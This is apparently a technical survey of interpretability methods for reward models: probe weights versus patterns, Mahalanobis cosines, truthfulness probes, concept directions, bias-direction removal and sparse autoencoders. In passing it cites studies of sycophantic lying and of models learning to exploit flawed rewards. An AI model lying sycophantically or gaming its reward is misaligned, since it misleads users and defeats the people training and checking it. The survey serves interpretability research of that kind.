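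Converting every probe into a pattern and comparing it with $Sw$ is too lenient a test, because a pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions they make, as Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*. They trained two models to predict age from the brain scans of 2,600 people. One model could use only a block around the ventricles, and the other only one hemisphere. Both predicted age with errors within 6% of an unrestricted model's. Their patterns looked very similar, and neither showed which areas the model had ignored.

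The same thing happens in the two-coordinate example, where a probe with weights $(1, 0)$ ignores the second coordinate and misses half of the reward's variance. But its pattern is proportional to $(100, 0)$, which has a cosine of 0.995 with $Sw$. A better test of whether a difference of means contains the information needed to recover the head is to convert the difference into a filter with $S^{-1}$ and compare that filter with $w$.

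### What the data leave undetermined

That conversion fails when $S$ has no inverse, because the states then never vary along some direction $n$. Exact scores, like preference data, cannot determine the weight along $n$, since $w$ and $w + cn$ fit the scores equally well for any number $c$. A probe whose weight along $n$ differs from the head's will have a cosine with $w$ below one, even if it predicts every score perfectly.

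A small sample creates the same problem even when the states could vary in every direction. Nadaf's depth measurements used 695 preference pairs, so take 700 as a realistic sample. The difference between the two states of a pair provides one linear equation for $w$, and 700 equations cannot fix 4,096 unknowns. They determine the part of $w$ that lies in the span of the 700 differences, and leave at least 3,396 dimensions free. Least-squares software usually fills the gap by choosing the shortest vector that fits, which is the projection of $w$ onto the span. If $P$ is that projection, the cosine with the true direction is

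$$\frac{\lVert Pw \rVert}{\lVert w \rVert} \approx \sqrt{\frac{700}{4096}} = 0.41,$$

where the approximation assumes that $w$ has no special relation to the span. Training probably does create such a relation, since it shapes the states so that good and bad responses differ along $w$. There is no need to guess, because anyone with the head can project $w$ onto the span and compute the ceiling exactly. The ceiling applies to differences of means, ridge regression and logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights as well, since all of them return a combination of the training vectors. Using the 1,400 individual scores instead of the 700 differences raises the approximate ceiling to 0.58.

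Yes-or-no labels contain even less information. When there are fewer training differences than dimensions and the differences are linearly independent, a linear probe can fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. Perfect accuracy on the training pairs is then no evidence that the probe has found the known direction, and the regularization penalty strongly influences which of the many directions that fit perfectly the probe returns.

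Patterns need much less data, because most of the variance in activations usually lies along a small number of directions. One way to count these is the effective dimension

$$D = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} S)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(S^2)},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. It equals the full dimension $d$ if all principal axes have equal variance, and 1 if a single axis has all of it. When $w$ is unrelated to the axes of $S$, the cosine between $w$ and its own pattern is about $\sqrt{D/d}$. With an effective dimension of 100 in a 4,096-dimensional state, that is 0.16. A difference of means estimated from unlimited data would therefore look almost perpendicular to the head, although 0.16 is still ten times the typical cosine of a random direction.

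Under the same assumptions, a difference of means from 700 labelled responses has a cosine of about 0.90 with the true pattern. Its sampling error depends on the ratio of $D$ to the number of responses and hardly at all on the full dimension. An unpenalised filter also depends on weights estimated along thousands of low-variance directions, so it varies much more from sample to sample.

### Weighting the comparison by the data

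The ordinary cosine treats all directions alike, including those along which the states hardly move. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared probes with a version that weights directions by their variance, the Mahalanobis cosine:

$$\cos_S(u, v) = \frac{u^\top S v}{\sqrt{u^\top S u}\,\sqrt{v^\top S v}}.$$

The numerator is the covariance between the scores $u \cdot h$ and $v \cdot h$, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two sets of scores. When one vector is the probe's and the other is the reward direction, the cosine is the correlation between the probe's output and the reward, shown in the last column of the table above.

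The Mahalanobis cosine measures how well a probe predicts the reward on a particular dataset. For the difference of means in the example, it is 0.71. For the same two vectors on a new set of responses where both coordinates have a variance of 1, it is 0.20. A probe can therefore predict the reward well on one kind of response and poorly on another, even if neither the probe nor the head changes. A Mahalanobis cosine is meaningful only if the researcher states which data were used to compute $S$, and those data should not include the responses used to train the probe.

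Chance agreement is also higher for the Mahalanobis cosine than for the ordinary cosine. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an ordinary cosine with a magnitude of around 0.016. If the effective dimension is 100, the magnitude of their Mahalanobis cosine is typically around 0.1.

Both measures belong in a report on a known readout. The ordinary cosine is right for claims about the head's weights, or about how far adding the probe's direction to a state would move the reward. The Mahalanobis cosine is better suited to claims about monitoring responses like those in the dataset. If only the Mahalanobis cosine is high, the probe predicts the reward on these data using weights that differ from the head's. The ordinary cosine can also be the higher of the two. With $k = 1$ in the table, ridge regression has an ordinary cosine of 0.995, but its scores correlate only 0.95 with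 the reward because a small error on the high-variance coordinate changes the scores a lot.

#### Truthfulness probes

Ying and colleagues used the Mahalanobis cosine to study why truthfulness probes work on some kinds of statements but fail on others. They prepared true and false definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. They added cases of sycophantic lying, in which the model abandoned its own answer to agree with the user. They also added a set in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements broke the instruction. In the main experiments, they trained logistic probes on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaging activations over the tokens of each response.

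Accuracy here is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four. They mostly failed on sycophantic lying and the dishonesty prompt, with AUROCs of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so a shared direction existed even though training on one kind of statement did not find it.

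Ying and colleagues then compared the probes trained on each pair of datasets. The Mahalanobis cosine, with $S$ taken from the test data, explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe trained on one dataset transferred to the other. The ordinary cosine explained 56%. It was near zero for most pairs, including some that transferred almost perfectly. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. The states had 8,192 dimensions, but the researchers estimated their effective dimensionality to be below 100.

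Much of the 98% follows from the definition of the Mahalanobis cosine. If a dataset's own probe separates its classes well, another probe whose scores correlate with that probe's scores must separate them too. For example, if two Gaussian classes are of equal size and the best linear probe's scores correlate 0.9 with the labels, probes whose Mahalanobis cosines with the best probe are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 have AUROCs of 0.63, 0.76 and 0.90, which is close to a straight line. Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical account of the linear relation to future work, and this calculation may provide most of that account. It is consistent with their simulations on five synthetic distributions, including heavy-tailed and skewed ones, where $R^2$ was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine but ranged from 0.01 to 0.55 for the ordinary cosine.

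Their evidence therefore supports the Mahalanobis cosine as a measure of whether two probes make the same predictions, but it does not show whether either probe found a direction that the model reads. The researchers extracted several mutually perpendicular directions that each predicted truthfulness well across all domains. When they added directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the domain-specific ones slightly raised the model's preference for correct answers, and the general one slightly lowered it. Truthfulness has no known readout against which to check which of these directions is the right one.

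### How stable probe directions are in practice

The derivations imply that weights and patterns will differ on real activations, and that the weights will be less stable. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested both predictions on a large set of probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks and saved the hidden states while the models wrote out their reasoning step by step. They then inserted each state into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" otherwise.

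For every task and each of three late layers, they trained a logistic probe to tell the two kinds of state apart, for a total of 150 probes across the two models. They standardised the coordinates, penalised squared weights, and chose the penalty by cross-validation on separate questions. At the layers they focused on, the average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

Mehrafarin and Konstas converted the weights back to the original coordinates and then computed each probe's pattern. The median cosine between weights and pattern was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. The median cosine between the patterns and the differences of class means was 0.99. Haufe and colleagues showed that these two directions agree exactly for least squares, so the 0.99 is close to a mathematical identity and is not independent evidence that the patterns are right.

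They also trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and recorded the cosine between the two least similar versions. The median was 0.82 for Llama's weights and 0.84 for Qwen's, compared with 0.99 for both models' patterns. Any two of the five training sets shared three quarters of their data, so weights trained on separate questions would probably agree less.

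Patterns are more stable than weights because high-variance directions dominate them and are easy to estimate, but stability does not make them the better answer to every question. In the two-coordinate example, every large sample gives a difference of means close to $(10, 1)$, even though the head is $(0.1, 1)$. Without a known readout, Mehrafarin and Konstas could not check whether the weights or the patterns were closer to what the later layers used.

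#### Accurate probes with unrepeatable directions

Agreement can be much worse than in those 150 probes. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two 512-dimensional internal states. They used five random seeds to train probes for properties of maze cells, and measured the average cosine between the directions from different seeds. The table gives the results for the network's high-level state at the last step.

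| Property of the cell | Accuracy | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 100% | 0.79 |
| Corner on a path | 81.0% | 0.19 |
| Junction | 77.8% | 0.07 |
| Near the goal | 84.9% | 0.06 |
| Near the start | 83.0% | 0.06 |
| Dead end | 83.5% | 0.02 |

Random directions in this space have an average absolute cosine of 0.035, so the dead-end probes agreed no better than chance. Their accuracies may overstate what they learned, because a probe for a rare property can score well by nearly always predicting no. The instability also depended on which of the network's states was probed. On the other state, probes for corners reached 88.2% accuracy and an agreement of 0.81.

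These are ordinary cosines, so they can't show whether the probes used different information or made nearly the same predictions and differed only along directions in which the states barely vary. The Mahalanobis cosine between seeds would distinguish the two cases. Either way, it would be a mistake to report one of these directions as "the dead-end direction", since another seed would have produced an unrelated one.

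Rodrigues and Kang also projected the probe directions out of the network's states and let it continue. On Sudoku and maze puzzles, this had a small effect, similar to that of removing random directions. The probes could read the information, but the network did not depend on the particular directions they had found.

A reward head provides a reference for judging such results. Removing $w$ from the final state makes the score the same for every response. Removing the pattern $Sw$ has nearly as large an effect. In the example, the head's output on the altered states becomes $-0.098h_1 + 0.98h_2$. This output is uncorrelated with the original reward, and that lack of correlation holds for any $S$. A removal test can therefore distinguish either direction from a random one, but it is a poor way to tell a filter from a pattern.

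#### Control tasks

Researchers questioned whether a probe's accuracy was meaningful before they questioned its direction. A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself from whatever information is in the activations. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure this, in which a researcher trains the same kind of probe on artificial labels. Selectivity is the real probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of this control probe. Low selectivity suggests that the probe would have done well on almost any labels.

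Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls of this kind because states from early in the reasoning were more likely to recover the answer, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. In one control, every state at a given position received the same random label. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The control probes reached AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.55 on Llama, against 0.84 for the real probes, so position explained only part of the real probes' performance. On one of the tasks used with Qwen, judging causation, the real probe reached only 0.52, slightly below the first control.

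Control tasks help guard against reading too much into a probe's accuracy, but they do not test whether the probe found the right direction. In the two-coordinate example, the difference of means would be far more accurate than any probe trained on shuffled labels, but its cosine with the head would still be 0.20.

### Designing the test on a reward head

A probing experiment on a reward model can compare the fitted direction with $w_r$. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 is a suitable model, with states taken at the last token after the final norm.

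The sample should be large enough to determine every direction. With 5,000 prompts and four responses to each, subtracting the prompt averages from the states and scores leaves 15,000 independent differences, almost four times the number of dimensions. Another 1,000 prompts can form the test set. All responses to a prompt must be in the same set, or a probe could benefit from recognising the prompt. Repeating the fits with 700, 2,000 and 5,000 differences would show how much of any disagreement between the probe and the known direction is due to too little data.

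The labels should come from the model, since a probe trained on human choices may correctly depart from $w_r$. Three kinds of label are useful:

- Exact scores, recomputed in high precision from the saved states. Least squares must recover $w_r$ from these once the sample is large enough, so they test the pipeline more than the method.
- Random choices between two responses to the same prompt, drawn from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Skywork's scores for the two answers to the apples problem were almost 23 points apart, which makes the choice practically certain. Dividing all the gaps by a constant before drawing the labels makes them less predictable and leaves the direction unchanged.
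- "Good" and "bad" labels from a threshold on the centred score. This is closest to how people usually build probing datasets, and it is where the shape of the distribution could matter.

On each set of labels, the researcher would fit a difference of means, the same vector multiplied by the inverse of $S$, and a logistic probe. Where there are scores, the researcher would also fit a ridge regression. Penalties should range from far below the smallest variances to far above the largest. Cross-validation can pick the penalty that predicts best on 700 differences, but that penalty may distort the direction considerably, so the researcher would plot the cosine against the penalty instead of relying on a single choice. Software that sums the squared errors instead of averaging them needs a penalty $n$ times as large for the same effect, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

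For every fit, researchers should report the ordinary cosine with $w_r$, the Mahalanobis cosine on the test prompts, and the agreement between probes trained on separate halves of the prompts. They should list the value a sound method would reach next to each result. For the ordinary cosine, this value is the cosine between $w_r$ and $Sw_r$ for a difference of means, and between $w_r$ and $(S+kI)^{-1}Sw_r$ for ridge regression with penalty $k$. If a probe is trained on fewer examples than there are dimensions, its cosine with $w_r$ can be no higher than the cosine between $w_r$ and the projection of $w_r$ onto the span of the training vectors. Estimating $S$ requires no labels, so researchers can use many more responses for it than for training the probes.

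Four controls would help to interpret a mismatch. Shuffling the scores within each prompt shows how much agreement to expect by chance. Replacing $w_r$ with random vectors, while keeping the same states, shows whether the real head is unusually easy to recover. ArmoRM's 19 rows and FsfairX's head share their frozen layers, so they provide real alternative heads for comparison. The researcher can also simulate Gaussian states with the same covariance as the real ones, label them with $w_r$, and fit the same probes. If a logistic probe recovers $w_r$ from the simulated states but not as well from the real ones, the likely cause is the shape of the real distribution. If it does equally poorly on both, the cause is more likely the penalty, the sample size or an error in the code.

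## Finding out what a reward direction responds to

A probe can recover $w_r$ without showing which properties of text, such as length or politeness, raise the score.

Most attempts to identify those properties assume that a hidden state is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes a version in which the directions are nearly perpendicular, and notes that one human concept may correspond to several of them. If the final state is $h \approx \sum_j c_j v_j$, the score is

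$$r \approx b + \sum_j c_j\,(w_r \cdot v_j).$$

The model file contains $w_r$ but not the directions $v_j$ or the typical sizes of the $c_j$, and both matter. Suppose $w_r$ has a dot product of 2 with an accuracy direction and 0.5 with a length direction. If two responses differ by 1 unit in accuracy and 8 units in length, accuracy contributes 2 points to the gap between their scores and length contributes 4.

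### Testing a proposed meaning

To test whether a head responds to politeness, a researcher writes pairs of responses to the same prompt that differ in politeness and in as little else as possible. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of how models learn to exploit flawed rewards, uses 80 sentence pairs for each of three concepts, including deception, and matches each pair as closely as possible in length, structure and phrasing. It uses 60 of the pairs to find each concept's direction and the other 20 to check it. It avoids coding examples so that the direction does not depend on the vocabulary of one subject.

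The concept direction is the average difference between the two states of a pair, scaled to length 1:

$$\bar\delta = \text{average of } (h^+ - h^-), \qquad v = \frac{\bar\delta}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert}.$$

Like any difference of means, $v$ is a pattern, so it describes how the hidden states shift when the property changes. Its alignment is its cosine with $w_r$. In the last step, the researcher intervenes by adding $\alpha v$ to a hidden state for several values of $\alpha$, and plots the score against $\alpha$.

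For states taken at the head's input, the alignment is a rescaled score difference:

$$\cos(v, w_r) = \frac{w_r \cdot \bar\delta}{\lVert w_r\rVert\,\lVert\bar\delta\rVert}.$$

The numerator is the average score of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones, so it can be computed from the scores alone. A positive alignment therefore means that the model scored the positive examples higher on average, but it does not show that the named property was the reason.

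### Six concepts in two reward models

Nadaf obtained the six concept vectors with this procedure, using the reward-lens library's default concepts and doses from −2 to 2. The slope in the table is the change in score per unit of $\alpha$.

| Concept | Skywork alignment | Skywork slope | Slope ÷ alignment | ArmoRM alignment | ArmoRM slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
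| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

The Skywork alignments are at least 15 times the typical size for a random direction (about 0.016). ArmoRM's are much smaller, and Nadaf concludes that its reward doesn't align cleanly with any single concept. However, ArmoRM's alignments are cosines with its average row, so they may understate how much its scores depend on the concepts.

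ArmoRM's slopes are about 1% of Skywork's, but much of that difference comes from the models' different scoring scales. The average score gap between the two responses in a helpfulness pair was 6.4 points on Skywork and 0.08 on ArmoRM. One unit of the helpfulness vector moves the score by 13% of that gap on Skywork and 10% on ArmoRM. For agreement, the figures are 16% and 4%.

The names of the Skywork concept directions are also doubtful. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both directions align positively with the reward head, and by almost the same amount. In Nadaf's separate bias tests, Skywork gave lower scores to confident wording, longer answers and flattering agreement, even though the confidence, verbosity and agreement directions all align positively with the head. Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. That could explain the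 result for agreement, but not the results for confidence and verbosity.

The bias tests used only two or three pairs each, so their results may be wrong. Alternatively, the positive examples in the concept pairs may have shared something else that Skywork rewards, such as more careful writing. Nadaf extracted directions for four broader qualities in the same way, and their pairwise cosines on Skywork ranged from 0.53 to 0.92, which suggests a large common component. Researchers could check whether the six concept directions also share a component by measuring the cosine between the confidence and hedging directions. That cosine should be clearly negative if the pairs isolated the named properties.

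### Why the straight lines add little

Nadaf found that Skywork's dose-response curves were almost perfectly straight, and took this as strong evidence that the model represents agreement as a linear direction. But by default the library extracts and adds concepts at the final layer, where nearly any vector would produce a straight line. If the researcher adds the vector after the final norm, the change in score is exactly

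$$w_r \cdot (h + \alpha v) - w_r \cdot h = \alpha\,\lVert w_r\rVert \cos(v, w_r).$$

The slope divided by the alignment is then $\lVert w_r\rVert$ for every vector, whether or not it represents a concept.

The relation is only approximate because the library adds the vector just before the norm, but the norm has little effect at these doses. A state of 4,096 entries with a root-mean-square size of 1 has length 64. Adding a vector of length 2 changes that length by at most about 3%, so the ratios in the table differ by less than 5%. A random unit vector with an alignment of 0.016 would also give a straight line, with a slope of about 0.05.

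The Skywork intervention is therefore a useful check that the code works, but it adds almost no evidence beyond the alignments, which are close to rescaled score differences.

### Intervening at an earlier layer

An intervention at an earlier layer can give a result that the head's weights don't determine, because the remaining layers process the altered state. It can also detect a concept that a middle layer stores along a direction perpendicular to $w_r$, which a projection onto $w_r$ would miss.

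A natural amount to add is the average difference $\bar\delta_\ell$ between the pairs' states at layer $\ell$. The researcher adds it to the negative examples and divides the average rise in score by the average score gap between the pairs. At the final state, after the norm, this ratio is 1 for any set of pairs. At layer 16 it might be close to zero, because later layers don't use the vector or because the property is still stored at other tokens. A ratio near 1 at layer 16 would be evidence that the later layers turn this direction into reward.

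The effect of adding a vector to a model's activations depends on the vector's size. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports tests of adding a vector meant to make two generative models perform a particular task. When the vector was scaled to match the natural change in activations, it had almost no effect at the tested layer. At the much larger size that researchers conventionally use, it changed the answer in both models. The Llama model didn't respond to other vectors of that larger size, but the Qwen model responded to several of them. A large vector can thus change the output through a route the model hardly uses on ordinary inputs, and the effect may not be specific to the concept.

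*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) points out that researchers rarely know the right layer for an intervention in advance, and that testing a single fixed layer can make the intervention look unreliable when it would work well at another. The paper also reports that the best layers tended to be those where the difference vectors from separate pairs pointed in similar directions, which a researcher can measure before intervening. A convincing test on a reward model would cover many layers, use natural doses, and include random vectors and vectors from shuffled pairs as controls.

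### Removing a direction from the score

Researchers can also remove a direction and see which of the model's preferences change. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this for several biases in five reward models. Three were newer Skywork models, one came from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and one was an older model based on DeBERTa. For each bias they built a difference-of-means direction $p$ from final-layer states and subtracted each state's component along it. In a model with a linear head, this changes the score to

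$$r' = r - (w_r \cdot p)(p \cdot h).$$

The method therefore subtracts a multiple of a probe's output from the reward. On the pairs used to build $p$, this reduces the average score gap to exactly zero for any property, so the informative results are those that cover new examples or show what else changed.

#### Length and uncertainty

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues gave each of a set of grade-school maths problems a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer. The rewrites averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the concise correct answers. An unbiased model should rank the concise and verbose correct answers above the incorrect answer equally often.

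To test for uncertainty bias, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. The hedging penalty in the table is how many percentage points accuracy falls when the correct answer is hedged, averaged over four question sets.

| Model | Accuracy, concise | Accuracy, verbose: before → after removal | Hedging penalty: before → after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 |
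| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 |

DeBERTa favoured long answers so strongly that it seemed competent on verbose ones, and removing the direction reduced its accuracy on them to roughly chance. The four newer models were biased against long answers and often ranked a wrong answer above a long correct one. Removing the direction closed most of the gap for three of them but had little effect on Skywork-Llama-8B. The newer models' accuracy on concise answers changed by less than one point.

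The uncertainty results are more consistent, as the penalty almost disappeared in every newer model. But removal also weakened some reasonable preferences. On the maths questions that Skywork-Llama-8B had ranked correctly, it scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one every time before removal and 60% of the time afterwards.

A related test added labels of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the label a model preferred and whether the answer was correct. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 on Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 on Skywork-Llama-8B. In the second model, the directions apparently carried information about correctness as well as bias.

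#### Position

Fein and colleagues also classify position bias as simple, but the evidence is weaker. They moved the correct answer among the four options of multiple-choice questions and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across positions. On maths questions, the standard deviation fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa, but only from 17.2 to 16.0 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, and it barely changed for Skywork-Llama-8B. When the options appeared in a sentence instead, Skywork-Llama-8B's gap between first and last position fell from 24.3 to 19.1 points.

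#### Effects on other responses

On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, removing the length, position or uncertainty direction lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the scores changed much more. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the average score gap between good and bad responses fell from 10.7 points to 7.6 without the uncertainty direction, and to 5.5 with all three kinds of direction removed. In another Skywork model, removing uncertainty alone cut the gap from 20.2 to 5.2.

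Fein and colleagues interpret the narrower gaps as a sign that spurious influences are gone. The directions may also have carried part of the legitimate quality signal, while enough of that signal remained elsewhere in the state to preserve the rankings. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

They also tested best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of many responses. With 64 answers to each maths problem, removing the length direction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007 and raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the accuracy gain came from DeBERTa, and no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. For open-ended prompts, the researchers built a new length direction from the longest and shortest responses, because the right direction depends on the data and one found on maths problems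 may not represent length elsewhere.

### Biases that resist removal

Removing sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's mistaken suggestion, did not work well. Fein and colleagues tested each model on questions it had got right unaided. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing an agreement direction reduced this in many cases but also reduced helpful agreement, meaning acceptance of correct suggestions on questions the model had got wrong. On one set of questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of giving in to wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, and its helpful agreement fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B gave in to wrong suggestions more often after removal, and its helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

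The contrast pairs help explain this because they compared agreeing with disagreeing, whether or not the user was right. The direction could therefore represent agreement in general but not misplaced agreement specifically. Classifiers trained to separate misplaced agreement from correct agreement did little better than chance on most of the models, which suggests that no single direction would remove one and leave the other.

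The researchers also class sensitivity to model style as complex. They measured whether scores rose for text to which a particular language model assigned a higher probability than other models did. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude and reached 0.37 in one case.

The case for treating style differently from length is not strong, however. Fein and colleagues trained a classifier for each bias, removed its direction and then trained another classifier. The AUROC fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62 for style, and from 0.84–1.00 to 0.51–0.77 for length. Style was harder to detect than length at first, and after a single removal it was still no easier to detect.

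### Editing the head to correct errors

Removing a direction from every state gives the same scores as removing it from a linear head. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits the head, using directions for several kinds of flawed response, such as legal answers stripped of necessary caveats. It subtracts $\alpha P w_r$ from $w_r$, where $P$ projects onto the span of those directions. Across eight reward models, the edit raised accuracy on new examples of the targeted flaws by an average of 21.1 percentage points. On other flaws, three models became slightly worse.

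The chosen $\alpha$ was above 1 for every model, so the edit reversed the head's component in the span of the directions instead of just removing it. At $\alpha = 2.5$, the largest value, the component becomes −1.5 times what it was, and the model penalises features it used to reward. The results show that the directions are useful for correcting errors, but not how much removal alone would achieve at these settings.

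Liu and colleagues built the directions only from pairs in which the model had scored the flawed response higher, which raised the directions' average cosine with $w_r$ from −0.05 to 0.24. This selection guarantees a positive cosine, since each selected difference has a positive dot product with $w_r$, but they take the increase as evidence that the selected pairs better isolate what the model rewards. A more informative comparison tested whether the errors came from a general preference for long, polished writing. Removing a style direction, built from long and short responses, lowered the rate of correct choices on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, while removing the full directions raised it by 16.7 points.

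### ArmoRM's labelled heads

Each of ArmoRM's 19 rows has a name, but the name may not describe what the row responds to. Wang and colleagues fitted the rows to ratings from eight datasets, and a row can predict its ratings from anything that correlates with them. Their RewardBench results are for the combined score, so they don't validate the individual names.

One audit posted on an online forum found that only 1 of the 19 heads was a valid predictor of human choices on hh-rlhf, a dataset of human preferences, compared with 17 on RewardBench. The audit deserves little weight because, according to a notice on the post, the forum automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with language models. The test is also a poor check of whether the heads measure what their names describe, since a head could measure verbosity perfectly without predicting which response people prefer.

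In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a better test on a different model, which has five heads that each score one quality of a response from 1 to 5. They took 200 good responses and had a language model damage one quality at a time, with human reviewers correcting the edits. In every case the matching head's average score fell the most, by 0.93 for clarity but only 0.15 for accuracy. The edits that damaged clarity also lowered the instruction-compliance score by 0.86, so the heads were not independent. The language model that made the edits had also supplied half of the ratings used to train the heads, so the test may partly measure agreement with how that model rates each quality. Researchers could run the same test on ArmoRM's 19 rows, preferably with edits from a source not used for its training data.

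## Testing sparse features against the reward head

A concept direction can only test a property that a researcher has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn directions, often tens of thousands, without a researcher choosing the properties first. In a reward model, researchers can use the head's weights to calculate how many points each direction adds to a score and how much of the score the SAE misses.

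### Splitting a score into latents

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on the states $h$ that the head reads, after the final norm. The SAE's bias, its active latents and an error $e$ then add up to each state:

$$h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i d_i + e.$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its dictionary vector. Applying the head to both sides gives

$$r = (w_r \cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}} + b) + \sum_i f_i\,(w_r \cdot d_i) + w_r \cdot e.$$

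The first term is the same for every response. Each latent contributes its activation times $w_r \cdot d_i$, where $w_r \cdot d_i$ is a fixed number computed from the weights of the SAE and the head. The equation is exact only because it includes the last term, the error. Nadaf includes the decomposition in the reward-lens library, but writes it as an approximation without the error term. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also omits the error term, and uses the sum as a "reward scorecard" to find latents that inflate the scores of bad responses.

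The error term $w_r \cdot e$ can decide which response the model prefers. Suppose a model scores the chosen response 5 and the rejected one 3, while the constant and the latents add up to 4.2 for the chosen response and 4.4 for the rejected one. The error terms are then 0.8 and −1.4. The latents alone would favor the rejected response, so an explanation that listed only the largest latents would attribute to them a preference they don't produce. Since the true score is known, a researcher can always compute the error term and report it.

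For an SAE at a middle layer, the gradient of the reward has to replace $w_r$, so the contributions are only approximate.

### Why reconstruction error is a poor guide

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how much of the activation variance it explains. The two-coordinate example used for linear probes, with $S = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$ and $w = (0.1, 1)$, shows that explained variance can be a poor guide to the reward. The table compares three very small dictionaries.

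| What the dictionary keeps | Activation variance explained | Reward variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only | 99% | 50% |
| Second coordinate only | 1% | 50% |
| The reward itself, written along its pattern $(10, 1)$ | 50% | 100% |

The first dictionary looks nearly perfect by the usual measure but loses half of the reward. More generally, if an SAE leaves a fraction $u$ of the activation variance unexplained, the fraction of reward variance it misses can be as large as

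$$u \cdot \frac{\lVert w_r \rVert^2 \operatorname{tr} S}{w_r^\top S w_r}.$$

If $w_r$ is unrelated to the principal axes of $S$, the factor multiplying $u$ is about 4,096, the number of dimensions. An SAE would then have to explain about 99.98% of the activation variance before this bound ruled out the possibility that the SAE misses the whole reward.

That is the worst case. If the errors pointed in random directions, the SAE would lose about the same fraction of both variances. But training on squared error makes an SAE reconstruct low-variance directions poorly, as in the first row. Reward training may partly prevent this, since it probably makes the states vary more along $w_r$. The reconstruction error doesn't show which effect is larger, so the reward variance has to be measured separately.

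The third row shows that reward variance is not enough either. The dictionary in that row records the score and writes it back into the state, so it recovers every score without showing where the score comes from. (A real SAE would need two latents to do this, because latent activations can't be negative.)

This affects how an SAE for such a test should be trained. Beigi and colleagues add a penalty on the reward error to the usual loss:

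$$\lVert e \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(w_r \cdot e)^2.$$

The penalty makes sense for someone who wants the SAE's features to account for the whole reward. It is a problem for validation because it trains the SAE to capture the direction the head reads, so a small reward error mostly shows that training worked. A test of whether SAEs find the reward-relevant features unaided should leave $w_r$ out of the loss. Despite its title, *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) does this in its main method, which uses the reward only to select the training text.

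### The variance test

Nadaf proposed testing whether a small number of latents account for most of the reward variance on held-out data. Nadaf listed this as the next high-priority experiment, which had not yet been run, and nobody appears to have published results from it since. Nadaf writes that all the latents together leave "a small fraction" of the reward variance unexplained, but neither Nadaf nor Beigi and colleagues give a figure.

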